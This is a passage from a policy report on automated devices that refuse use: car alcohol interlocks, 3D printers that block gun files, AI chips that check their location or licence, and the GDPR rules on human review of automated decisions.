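| Hearing | A court case before the order, and usually a way to dispute a violation | None in the law |

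Interlocks generally also require breath samples during a journey. If the driver misses or fails one, the interlock typically sounds an alarm and logs the event, but it doesn't shut off the engine, because a sudden stop would be dangerous.

The log makes a later hearing more useful. If a driver blames mouthwash for a failed test, a reviewer can check whether the reading fell sharply within minutes or stayed high for an hour. But a hearing mainly protects the driver from further punishment and comes too late for the missed trip, so a retest is still the practical remedy on the day.

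Records from ordinary cars could help drivers contest mistakes in the same way, but the records could also harm drivers. Mondaq notes that the statute doesn't specify how long anyone may keep the data, and raises the possibility that insurers or the police could obtain it without the driver's knowledge. Storing the record in the car and releasing it only when the owner files an appeal could reduce this risk, but owners would also need to be able to read it.

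Interlocks are more precise partly because they test people with a record of drunk driving. If 1 in 20 attempts to start a car with an interlock involved an impaired driver, a device with 99.9% accuracy would be right in 98% of lockouts, compared with 36% for the general public. The 1 in 20 figure is invented, but the share of correct lockouts would certainly be higher for this group than for the general public.

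NHTSA cites a study which found that interlock laws reduce the number of alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes, especially where the laws cover all offenders. Newsmax argues that these laws are the better approach because they follow due process. But an interlock order comes only after a conviction, so it can't prevent a crash by someone the police have never caught.

### The deaths at stake and the missing rule

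In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more, about 30% of all traffic deaths, according to NHTSA. Mothers Against Drunk Driving persuaded the Senate to include the mandate, according to the Washington Examiner's *New infrastructure law will mandate drunken driving safety protocols*.

MADD's *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* argues that every month of delay means more than 1,000 preventable deaths and 25,000 preventable injuries. The deaths wouldn't all occur in that month, because old cars would stay on the road for years, but delaying the whole rollout by a month eventually loses one month of its full benefit. The figure is therefore about right if the technology would prevent nearly all of these deaths, which is far too optimistic with current sensors. If it prevented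 half of them, a month's delay would still lead to about 500 more deaths.

In a survey that NHTSA describes as relatively small, 63.4% of respondents supported the law. People may feel differently after a car wrongly prevents them from driving.

Opponents have tried to stop the rule in Congress. On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, that would have barred spending on Section 24220. The vote was 164 to 268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). A separate bill to repeal the mandate has stalled.

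NHTSA was supposed to issue the final rule by 15 November 2024. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which may explain the popular belief that cars will have kill switches in 2027. Hughes explains in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) that 2027 isn't a start date and that NHTSA gave no timeline in its February report. According to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), the agency had not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026. NHTSA's 2024 notice estimated that manufacturers would need at least 18 to 24 months to build finished alcohol sensors into their cars.

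Some drivers may get the technology before NHTSA issues a rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates new cars, plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. If manufacturers add such features before the rule, they will largely decide whether a driver can get a retest or an override.

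## 3D printers that must refuse to print guns

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require new 3D printers to check every design and refuse to print guns or certain gun parts. New York's governor signed the first on 27 May. California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). No printer has to refuse anything yet because, as with the car mandate, regulators must first write the rules. In both states, the requirement will apply only if the technology is found to be feasible.

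### From a design file to a refusal

A 3D printer builds an object out of thin layers, usually of plastic. The user starts with a file that describes the object's surface. A program called a slicer divides the object into layers and produces G-code, the instructions that move the printer's nozzle. The check for guns could run in the slicer, in the printer or on a company's server.

Under both laws, the printer may start a job only after a detection algorithm has evaluated and cleared the file. The algorithm could be a fixed list of forbidden files or a trained model, since neither law specifies which.

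These printers would therefore have to refuse any file that hadn't been evaluated, whereas a printer that only looked for guns would print anything it didn't recognise. A file might not be evaluated because the internet connection was down, or because the manufacturer had gone out of business and shut its server. Suppose a workshop prints 1,000 jobs a year, the algorithm wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless files, and the checking service is unreachable for 1% of jobs. Each year, the workshop would get about one refusal because the algorithm was wrong and about ten because the file couldn't be checked. An appeal would be little use against those ten, because there would be no decision to review.

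Neither definition appears to require a new check each time someone prints the same file. A manufacturer could attach a signed clearance to an approved file, much like Apple's notarization ticket, so the printer could print it offline. The printer would still need a connection for new designs unless it could evaluate them itself.

### What the enacted texts give the user

New York's rules are in two sections of state law, the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) and *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the California law and its earlier versions.

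| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers, and computer-controlled machines that cut material away | 3D printers |
| Who sets the accuracy standard | A state agency, after an expert working group reports | The Department of Justice, after the standards body ASTM International publishes a standard |
| Notice or reasons for the user | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
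| Override | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Appeal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Licensed gun makers | Exempt with a state gunsmith licence, a federal licence and the attorney general's written approval | No exemption |
| Makers of film props | No exemption | Exempt if they use the printer only for entertainment props |

Regulators could fill some of these gaps. New York's agency can issue any other rules it finds necessary, and California's Department of Justice can add its own processes and requirements. Either could require the printer to show the user that a file has been flagged and where to appeal. An override would be harder to add, because a printer that printed without clearance would no longer meet the definition. An appeal would fit the definition better, since a human reviewer could arguably clear a file that the algorithm had evaluated and flagged.

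California law allows licensed manufacturers to print guns, but the sales ban has no exemption for them, so once the ban applied they couldn't buy a new printer that would do it. The Department of Justice could correct this, because it is allowed to add exceptions that are consistent with preventing illegal production.

TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* explains that people who already own a printer can keep using it. They may have trouble selling it, though, because both sales bans cover any printer without a blocker and neither law exempts used ones.

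### Why shape is weak evidence

A design file contains an object's geometry but usually not its purpose. A tube could be a gun barrel or a pipe. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) cites Rory Mir of EFF, who says an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a small part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. A film prop may copy a real pistol's outline exactly. The file also can't show whether the person printing it has a licence.

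Gun parts may not look like guns. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) points out that most "3D-printed guns" are only partly printed. The maker prints the component that would normally carry the serial number and combines it with other parts, so the algorithm has to recognise a single component instead of a whole pistol.

The main detection methods would make different mistakes:

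| Method | Harmless files it would probably block | Gun files it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching against a list of known files | Almost none, if the list is accurate | Any file that someone has changed, even slightly |
| Similarity to known shapes | Pipes, brackets, hooks and props | Parts split into pieces or hidden inside a larger object |
| Trained classifier | Ordinary parts that resemble its training examples | New designs, and designs altered to fool it |

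Fabbaloo gives the example of a user who evades detection by attaching a gun part to the side of a model elephant, printing the whole thing, and cutting the elephant off. A system could catch some tricks like this by searching for gun parts inside larger objects, but it would then have to check many more harmless shapes that it could mistake for gun parts.

New York allows its agency to keep a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and to share it with printer makers and software developers. Recipients may not publish its contents. This restriction would stop the library from becoming a convenient collection of gun designs, but a user whose hook matched an entry couldn't inspect the entry to explain the difference. Anyone with a printer could still alter a file until it passed.

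### One small test

Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that geometric search is "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". He has a commercial interest in that view, and Lieb's article gives no error rates to support it.

In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to sort images of 3D models into ten classes, including pistols, revolvers, toy guns, cups and horses. They made the images from the G-code for 22 models, turning each model to many angles and drawing its outline from three directions. The best version of the network classified 93.6% of the test images correctly.

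The 93.6% is neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate, and it is weak evidence of how a printer would perform in someone's home. The researchers divided the images at random, so the test images were mostly new views of models the network had already seen. They didn't test the network on an unfamiliar gun or bracket. Their models of pistols and revolvers also appear to include a prop Beretta, so an object correctly classified as a gun wasn't always dangerous. Confusing a pistol with a revolver counted as an error, although a printer should refuse both.

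In a second test, the network received simulated camera images of the object being printed. Its accuracy reached 78.4%, but it needed an average of about 71 of the roughly 100 images in a typical sequence to reach a decision. By then the printer would have completed most of the object.

The base rate matters here as much as it does for malware. Suppose Californians print 50 million objects a year and 5,000 of them are illegal gun parts. An algorithm that catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would make 4,500 correct refusals and about 50,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% of its refusals would be correct. To raise that to 90%, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless objects. These numbers are invented, but NHTSA found the same problem with cars.

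Human review would be much more practical for printers than for cars. If half the people with wrong refusals appealed, and each appeal took ten minutes, two or three full-time reviewers could handle the year's 25,000 appeals. A day's delay would annoy most users but wouldn't leave them stranded. Many people also print the same popular designs, so clearing one file could prevent many later refusals. The main drawback would be the loss of privacy, because a company contesting a refusal would have to show its unreleased prototype to the reviewer.

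### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Supporters of print blocking can point to the older example of banknotes. Many colour copiers refuse to copy them, and some image editors, including Adobe Photoshop, refuse to open detailed pictures of them. These are also general-purpose tools that block one use for everybody, usually without an override.

Banknotes are much easier for machines to recognise than gun parts, because central banks can add marks for machines to find. Many notes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that copiers can detect. An ordinary picture is very unlikely to contain that pattern, so false positives should be rare. A counterfeiter also can't remove it without making the copy less convincing. People who design illegal guns won't add a warning mark to their files, and they can change a part's outer shape while keeping it functional.

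Copiers also have a different default. They copy anything in which they don't find a banknote, so a family photo needs no clearance. A printer law modelled on this default would block only recognised gun files and let people print unknown designs offline. It would miss more guns, but no design would be refused just because it hadn't been evaluated.

### How California's bill changed

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 2047 in February 2026. Early versions required the state to certify detection algorithms. By June the bill instead relied on manufacturers to attest that their printers complied, and in August legislators replaced most of what remained.

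| | Version of 15 June | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standards | By 1 September 2028 | Within 24 months of a finding that ASTM has published a suitable standard |
| Acceptable error rates | The standards had to include them | Not mentioned |
| Start of the sales ban | 1 December 2029 | One year after the state's standards, if it ever publishes any |
| Civil penalty for an illegal sale | Up to $25,000 | No amount stated |
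| Disabling the blocker to make guns | Misdemeanour | No offence |
| Exemptions | Licensed gun makers, law enforcement, several industries, prop studios and private resale of older printers | Entertainment props |

The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) helps explain the retreat. The committee's staff couldn't find any performance standards for detecting gun designs, and they doubted that the Department of Justice had the technical skill to write its own. They had also heard that ASTM wouldn't publish until a few months before the September 2028 deadline.

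Under the enacted law, the department must start checking for an ASTM standard by 1 July 2027 and check again every three months. It must also decide whether the standard shows that blocking is technologically feasible. If ASTM published a standard in mid-2028 and the department used its full two years, the sales ban would begin in the second half of 2031. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check, and the ban may never take effect.

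New York's working group can also report that blocking isn't feasible, which suspends the duty to write rules until the group reverses that finding. If it finds blocking feasible and everyone meets the deadlines, the ban should start around May 2029. Neither law defines "feasible" or sets an error rate that would make a blocker unacceptable. A system that recognised only exact copies of known files could certainly be built, but it would be easy to evade. One that caught altered files might also be possible to build and still wrongly block thousands of hooks.

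The deleted misdemeanour would have applied to anyone who knowingly disabled or circumvented a blocker "with intent to manufacture firearms", or sold a modified printer to help others make firearms illegally. EFF argued in April that this effectively criminalised open-source firmware, the freely modifiable software that runs many printers, but someone who installed such firmware to print toys would have lacked the required intent. However, an early version had no intent requirement for selling a modified printer, so a hobbyist who sold one with different firmware might have committed an offence.

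Legislators appear to have removed the offence soon after the committee's hearing on 30 June. The final act adds only to the state's Civil Code, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). So an owner who disables the blocker to print a bracket commits no offence under AB 2047, and New York's two sections don't punish this either. Printing a gun without a licence was already illegal in California.

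The intent requirement would have protected most honest users from prosecution while still threatening criminals, at least on paper. Without it, the penalty would mainly have deterred people who wanted to correct a mistake, because someone prepared to make illegal guns already risks prosecution.

### Evidence from recovered guns

As evidence of the danger, Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, cites 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers from an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. The Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) reports that San Diego police found printed guns and gun parts in the workshop of a 16-year-old they believe was planning a school shooting. California's police chiefs argue that blocking a print stops such weapons from being made, while prosecution often comes after someone has used one.

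The overall numbers are less clear. Everytown reports that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, but without the original count, that could be a rise from 10 to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000. Federal authorities received nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to Lieb, but they didn't report how many were printed. California's police recover about 11,000 untraceable "ghost guns" and machine-gun conversion kits a year. Officials say mail-order parts kits are far more common than guns printed from scratch, and a printer's blocker can't stop anyone from assembling a kit.

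One of Bauer-Kahan's examples is weaker than it first appears. Police in Santa Rosa seized three printers and 167 firearms, but 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. A homemade gun normally has no serial number to remove, so most of these guns probably came from ordinary manufacturers.

### Objections from printer users and developers

EFF calls printed guns rare and already illegal, and argues that blocking would not stop anyone determined to make one. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation in both states but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter designs or print elsewhere. They could also use an old printer or build one from common components. A blocker would have a better chance of stopping a teenager with a new printer and an unaltered downloaded file. How many guns it would prevent depends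 on how quickly someone publishes altered files that the blocker misses.

Opponents also worry about the effect on harmless designs. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told California's senators that printers lack the computing power to do the check themselves, so manufacturers would have to inspect everyone's designs through cloud services. A better processor could let some models do the check themselves, but it would make them more expensive. EFF fears that once the system existed, companies or governments could extend it to copyrighted objects or political material.

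Open-source developers may find it hardest to prove that the check can't be removed. The June bill described one design in which a printer would accept G-code only from a single approved slicer. That would make evasion harder but would also shut out independent slicers, even for people who never print anything resembling a gun. EFF expects manufacturers to use such restrictions to tie customers to their own software, parts and materials. Fabbaloo adds that small manufacturers might be unable to afford a detection system and that open-source printer designs wouldn't include one.

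Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* relays similar warnings from the electronics company Adafruit about the burden on schools, libraries and hospitals. California's last-minute exemption for props helps film studios, but EFF objected to an earlier version because it left out independent filmmakers and cosplayers. The enacted exemption covers only printers used exclusively for entertainment props, so a costume maker who also prints spare parts at home would probably not qualify.

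## AI chips that check their own location or licence

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. Once a foreign buyer has the chips, American officials have few ways to find out where they go next. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want to use the chips themselves to help enforce the rules. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, already offers software that estimates where a chip is. Designs for chips that would stop working without permission are still proposals.

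### Why put the rule in the chip

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the research group C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of chips moving along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS probably saw a small part of the trade, but nobody has a reliable base rate for estimating how many failed checks would involve smuggled chips.

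*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that export controls must be very broad to work on their own. Broad controls cost American companies sales and encourage other countries to build supply chains that exclude those companies. If a chip could prove its location, officials might approve sales to honest buyers that they would otherwise refuse.

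The proposals fall into three designs:

| Design | What the chip must show | Likely result of a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location report | It is close enough to a known server | The maker or the government finds out | Software in use |
| Renewable licence | It has current permission to run | The chip stops | Proposed |
| Workload check | Its computation stays within agreed limits | The chip refuses the computation | Proposed |

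Location and licence checks use fixed rules. A workload check could also use fixed limits, but might need a trained model to recognise some kinds of computation.

### Measuring distance by delay

In the most popular method of checking location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a built-in key, as in remote attestation, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres is therefore

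d ≤ 200 × t / 2.

A 10-millisecond round trip over fibre means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious limit would be 1,500 km in case a smuggler had set up a microwave link.

A short delay is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, because a smuggler can't make a signal travel faster than light or sign the reply without the chip's key, but a long delay is only weak evidence that the chip is far away. Suppose a data centre is 300 km from the server, and the nearest prohibited location is 1,900 km from the server. The reply has to arrive within 19 milliseconds to rule out that location. It normally takes 6 milliseconds, but if congestion adds 15, it takes 21 and could have come from 2,100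 km away, so the owner can no longer prove that the chip hasn't moved.

Repeating the check solves part of the problem, because congestion can only lengthen the delay and the server can keep the fastest of several replies. If 30% of replies were too slow and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would all fail only about six times in a million. But a cut undersea cable could delay all ten, and a second server on a different route would then help more than another attempt.

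### Why the response matters more than the check

A smuggler can disconnect the chip, and the server then gets no reply, just as it would if an honest data centre's connection had failed. Smugglers will ignore the system if nothing happens after a failed check, but if every failure shuts down the chips, honest owners will lose the use of theirs because of network faults.

Suppose that 200 foreign data centres have 5,000 chips each, and that smugglers have taken the chips from two of them. In one month, both fail the check, along with about ten (5%) of the other 198. Only two of the twelve failures, about 17%, involve smuggling. If a chip earns $2 an hour, an immediate shutdown costs the ten data centres that still have their chips a total of $2.4 million a day.

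A better check that failed half as many honest owners would still leave them losing $1.2 million a day. If a failed check led to a phone call instead of a shutdown, they would lose almost nothing, even with the original check. These numbers are invented, but the response to a failed check would still affect losses more than the check's accuracy, unless honest owners very rarely failed it.

### Licences that run out

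A command to shut down can't reach a disconnected chip. The second design avoids this problem by making the chip stop unless it receives a new licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip. Each block would separately check for a current licence and stop the chip from working if there wasn't one. The same researchers had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. That version would be quicker to introduce, but a sophisticated attacker might defeat it by attacking a single point.

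Using thousands of licence-checking blocks would make a chip's check harder to bypass, but any of them could fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance a year of wrongly refusing a valid licence, and one refusal were enough to stop the chip, a chip with 5,000 blocks would have a 0.5% chance of stopping each year. A data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 50 a year. The owner would need to have them repaired or replaced, because a human reviewer's confirmation that the licence was valid would not make a chip accept it.

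A licence works much better than a delay check over a poor connection, because it can be a small signed file that is still valid if it arrives late or is delivered on a memory stick. If each licence lasts 30 days and the chip normally renews it daily, an honest owner can lose the connection for about four weeks before the chip stops working. A smuggler could also use the chip for those four weeks, and a longer licence would extend that time for both.

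The choice of who signs the licence also affects who can stop the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches* mentions designs in which several parties would have to agree before a chip could run. If there are five signatories, the number of signatures required for a renewal determines how many refusals will stop the chip:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chip | Chance that renewal fails by accident |
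|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 1 | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Less than 0.0001% |

The last column assumes that each signatory is independently unavailable 5% of the time. Requiring every signature lets any one government shut down everybody's chips, either on purpose or because its server breaks. If only one signature is required, one friendly government could keep smuggled chips running. Three of five is a reasonable compromise if the signatories are independent, though three allied governments could still act together.

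The licence issuer could also add conditions at each renewal. A company might buy a chip under one set of rules and find a year later that the new licence forbids its work. A contract could fix the conditions for the chip's lifetime, but enforcers could not then respond to new risks.

### Checking the computation

The third design would monitor what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a system called flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains the basic arrangement, in which a tamper-proof box holds the AI chip and a small supervising processor that watches every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count operations, limit the size of a training dataset or verify a model's architecture, and prove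 to outsiders that the chip had kept to the limits without revealing the owner's work.

The hardware is still only a concept. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building it into new chips, retrofitting existing chips, or changing only firmware or software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the hardware still needs robust protection against tampering, possibly by governments, and must not leak chip owners' intellectual property.

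A wrong decision here would be harder to contest than a failed location check. An owner can show that a chip is in the right building by letting an inspector read its serial number. If the supervisor mistook a large weather simulation for the training of a forbidden AI model, the owner's best evidence would be the code and data, which might be worth more than the chips. The reviewer would need access to this secret material, as with a company's unreleased prototype on a 3D printer, but could examine it inside the data centre and take away only the conclusion.

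A flexible system could also receive new limits after the sale, so control over those changes would matter as much as the right to appeal. The multi-party signatures described above could protect owners by preventing any one government or chipmaker from tightening the limits alone.

### The Chip Security Act

The location check is the only one of these ideas close to becoming American law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version, published by Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. A House committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

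Summaries of the bill often describe tracking as compulsory. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, says that chipmakers would have to track their processors' location. The version of 28 June 2026, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an addition to the House defence bill, gives the department more choice. It could accept any of these for chips sent abroad:

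- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a reliable company that it still controls all the chips
- delay checks with a trusted landmark server
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chips

The department would have a year to issue a final rule. The rule could require companies to report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm, but it would have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first. The department would decide how long this grace period lasts. A few days might be enough for a congested network, but a damaged undersea cable could require weeks.

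The June text doesn't give the chip's owner an appeal. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but the owner would have no right under the text to see or correct it. The text does carry over some administrative provisions from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a remedy would have to come from existing export law or the department's rule. The Commerce Secretary could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but only because of problems such as an undue burden on American competitiveness, so an owner with a faulty network connection couldn't use this waiver.

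Under the June text, a failed check wouldn't by itself stop a chip. The text doesn't direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It doesn't ban such mechanisms outright either, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Within two years of the Act becoming law, the department would have to study improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require stronger mechanisms. These requirements would apply when a company exported or transferred a chip, so an owner who kept an older chip in place wouldn't have to modify it.

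The department may also have few people to investigate failed checks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would add work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. If they also had to resolve hundreds of failed checks a month, owners could wait a long time for an answer.

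By November the Senate's defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put it in the final defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The same sources say the wording changed little in the final talks, though the final law could still differ in detail from the June text.

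### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking

Nvidia has publicly opposed remote off-switches. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), and argued that hackers could exploit such features. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* notes that its processors also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

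Hackers are a real danger, because anyone who stole the key for issuing shutdown commands could disable chips around the world. If chips relied on expiring licences, an attacker might also disable them by blocking renewals for long enough. The medical example is less relevant to the Chip Security Act, which covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's objection to off-switches also doesn't fully apply to location reports, since a false report can't stop a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* nevertheless argues that compulsory location checks could themselves make chips less secure. The risk would depend on how location is checked, since an in-person audit, for example, adds no code to the chip.

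Shortly before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under American export rules, and claimed that such chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The regulator demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor, which Nvidia denied existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The accusation illustrates a commercial risk of building an off-switch, though it isn't evidence that one exists. Foreign buyers can't easily verify that the switch would only ever disable smugglers' chips.

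Nvidia has since introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it to monitor their hardware, and it uses network delay, among other data, to estimate where each chip is. It was voluntary when it appeared in December 2025, but Nvidia later reportedly made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the company said on 30 November 2026 that it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

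The tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips, which weakens the industry's earlier claim that tracking might be technically infeasible. However, customers install the software, and it won't find chips if a new owner removes it. Nvidia also plans physical inspections. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. A cloud company that fails a check therefore can't tell whether it might lose its chip supply or how it could contest the loss.

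### What each remedy would cost in enforcement

Letting owners override a failed check wouldn't work. With the owner override that Schoen proposed for PCs, a smuggler who possessed the chip could sign a false location. The remaining remedies give honest owners more time or bring in other people. The table compares several possible responses when an honest data centre loses its connection for five days and when a smuggler disconnects a chip for good:

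| Response to a failed check | Work the honest owner loses | Work the smuggler gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 5 days | None |
| Allow 30 days, then stop | None | 30 days |
| Slow down in stages, then stop after 30 days | 0.4 days | 19.8 days |
| Inspect the site within 10 days, and stop the chip if it is missing | None | 10 days |
| Report the failure only | None | No limit |

In the staged version, the chip runs at full speed for three days, at 80% until day 14 and at 50% until day 30. This gives the owner a growing reason to fix the problem without an abrupt shutdown. However, an owner who is breaking the rules still gets the equivalent of almost 20 days of full-speed work, which could be enough to finish a valuable project. The slowdown could also hurt an honest owner more than the table suggests, because thousands of chips often train a model in step, and a few slow ones can hold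 up the rest.

Alerting a person before disabling a chip gives smugglers time to copy the results and move their chips. But an alert may also distinguish honest owners from smugglers unusually well, because an owner about to lose 5,000 chips has a strong reason to answer the phone, while a shell company that has vanished can't. The caller would still have to watch for front companies that answer promptly with forged documents.

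Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown protects chip owners from one government's mistake or political pressure, but it slows the response and lets smugglers benefit from any disagreement. If the parties need a week to meet, a smuggled chip can be used for another week. They could instead approve the criteria in advance and vote only on disputed cases, which would be faster but would protect owners less from a badly written rule.

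An inspection provides the best evidence, because the inspector can check the chips' identities against the export record regardless of network delay. At an invented price of $20,000 a visit, inspecting all twelve data centres in the earlier example would cost $240,000, about as much as one honest data centre would lose in a day's shutdown. But inspections need staff and the host country's cooperation, and an inspector who finds an empty rack still doesn't know where the chips went. The inspector can stop the next sale to that buyer, but can't switch off the missing chips unless they also need a licence.

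## Laws that require human review

Companies offer most of the appeals in the device cases voluntarily. But a few laws require a company to have a person reconsider an automated decision, or at least to give reasons and accept complaints. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for decisions about credit scores, job applications and social media posts, so it's often unclear whether they cover a phone that blocks an app or a car that won't start.

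### What Article 22 requires

The best-known law requiring human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. DPO Centre's *Article 22* reproduces the text, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR covers only personal data, so the processing must also involve information about an identifiable person.

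A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

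*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest can't be reduced to human intervention. An employee who reopens a case and confirms the result has intervened, but may not have considered the arguments of the person contesting it.

Article 22 of the GDPR has no general exception for security. Keeping a network secure can be a lawful reason to process personal data, but a company needs separate permission to let software decide alone. The preamble mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service only as examples of purposes for which a law might authorise such decisions. Without such a law, a vendor must rely on a contract or consent, and must then give the person a human review.

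In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities treated the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect. They considered another effect significant if, for example, it lasts a long time or excludes someone. They also warned that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve the software's results. The employee needs the authority and competence to change a result, and must consider all the relevant data.

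Someone who gets no review can complain to a data protection authority. For Google, Apple and Microsoft, this is usually Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* says that safeguards "may include" human intervention. This understates people's rights when a decision is based on their contract or consent, because the law then requires the safeguards to include a right to human intervention.

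### Two rulings on credit scores

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR bans certain automated decisions or only gives people a right that they must invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) pointed out that the answer has far-reaching consequences for both companies and the people affected. If it is a ban, a company has to comply even when nobody complains. The EU Court of Justice treated it as a ban in principle in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

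SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a person's credit score, and a lender then refused that person a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

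The SCHUFA ruling may matter for remote attestation. When people complain about Play Integrity, Google answers that each app's developer decides how to use its verdicts, which is much like SCHUFA's argument. If a bank refuses nearly every phone that lacks the device label, Google's verdict might count as the decision. But the verdict describes a phone and doesn't predict a person's behaviour, and a customer who can still use the bank's website may not be significantly affected. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

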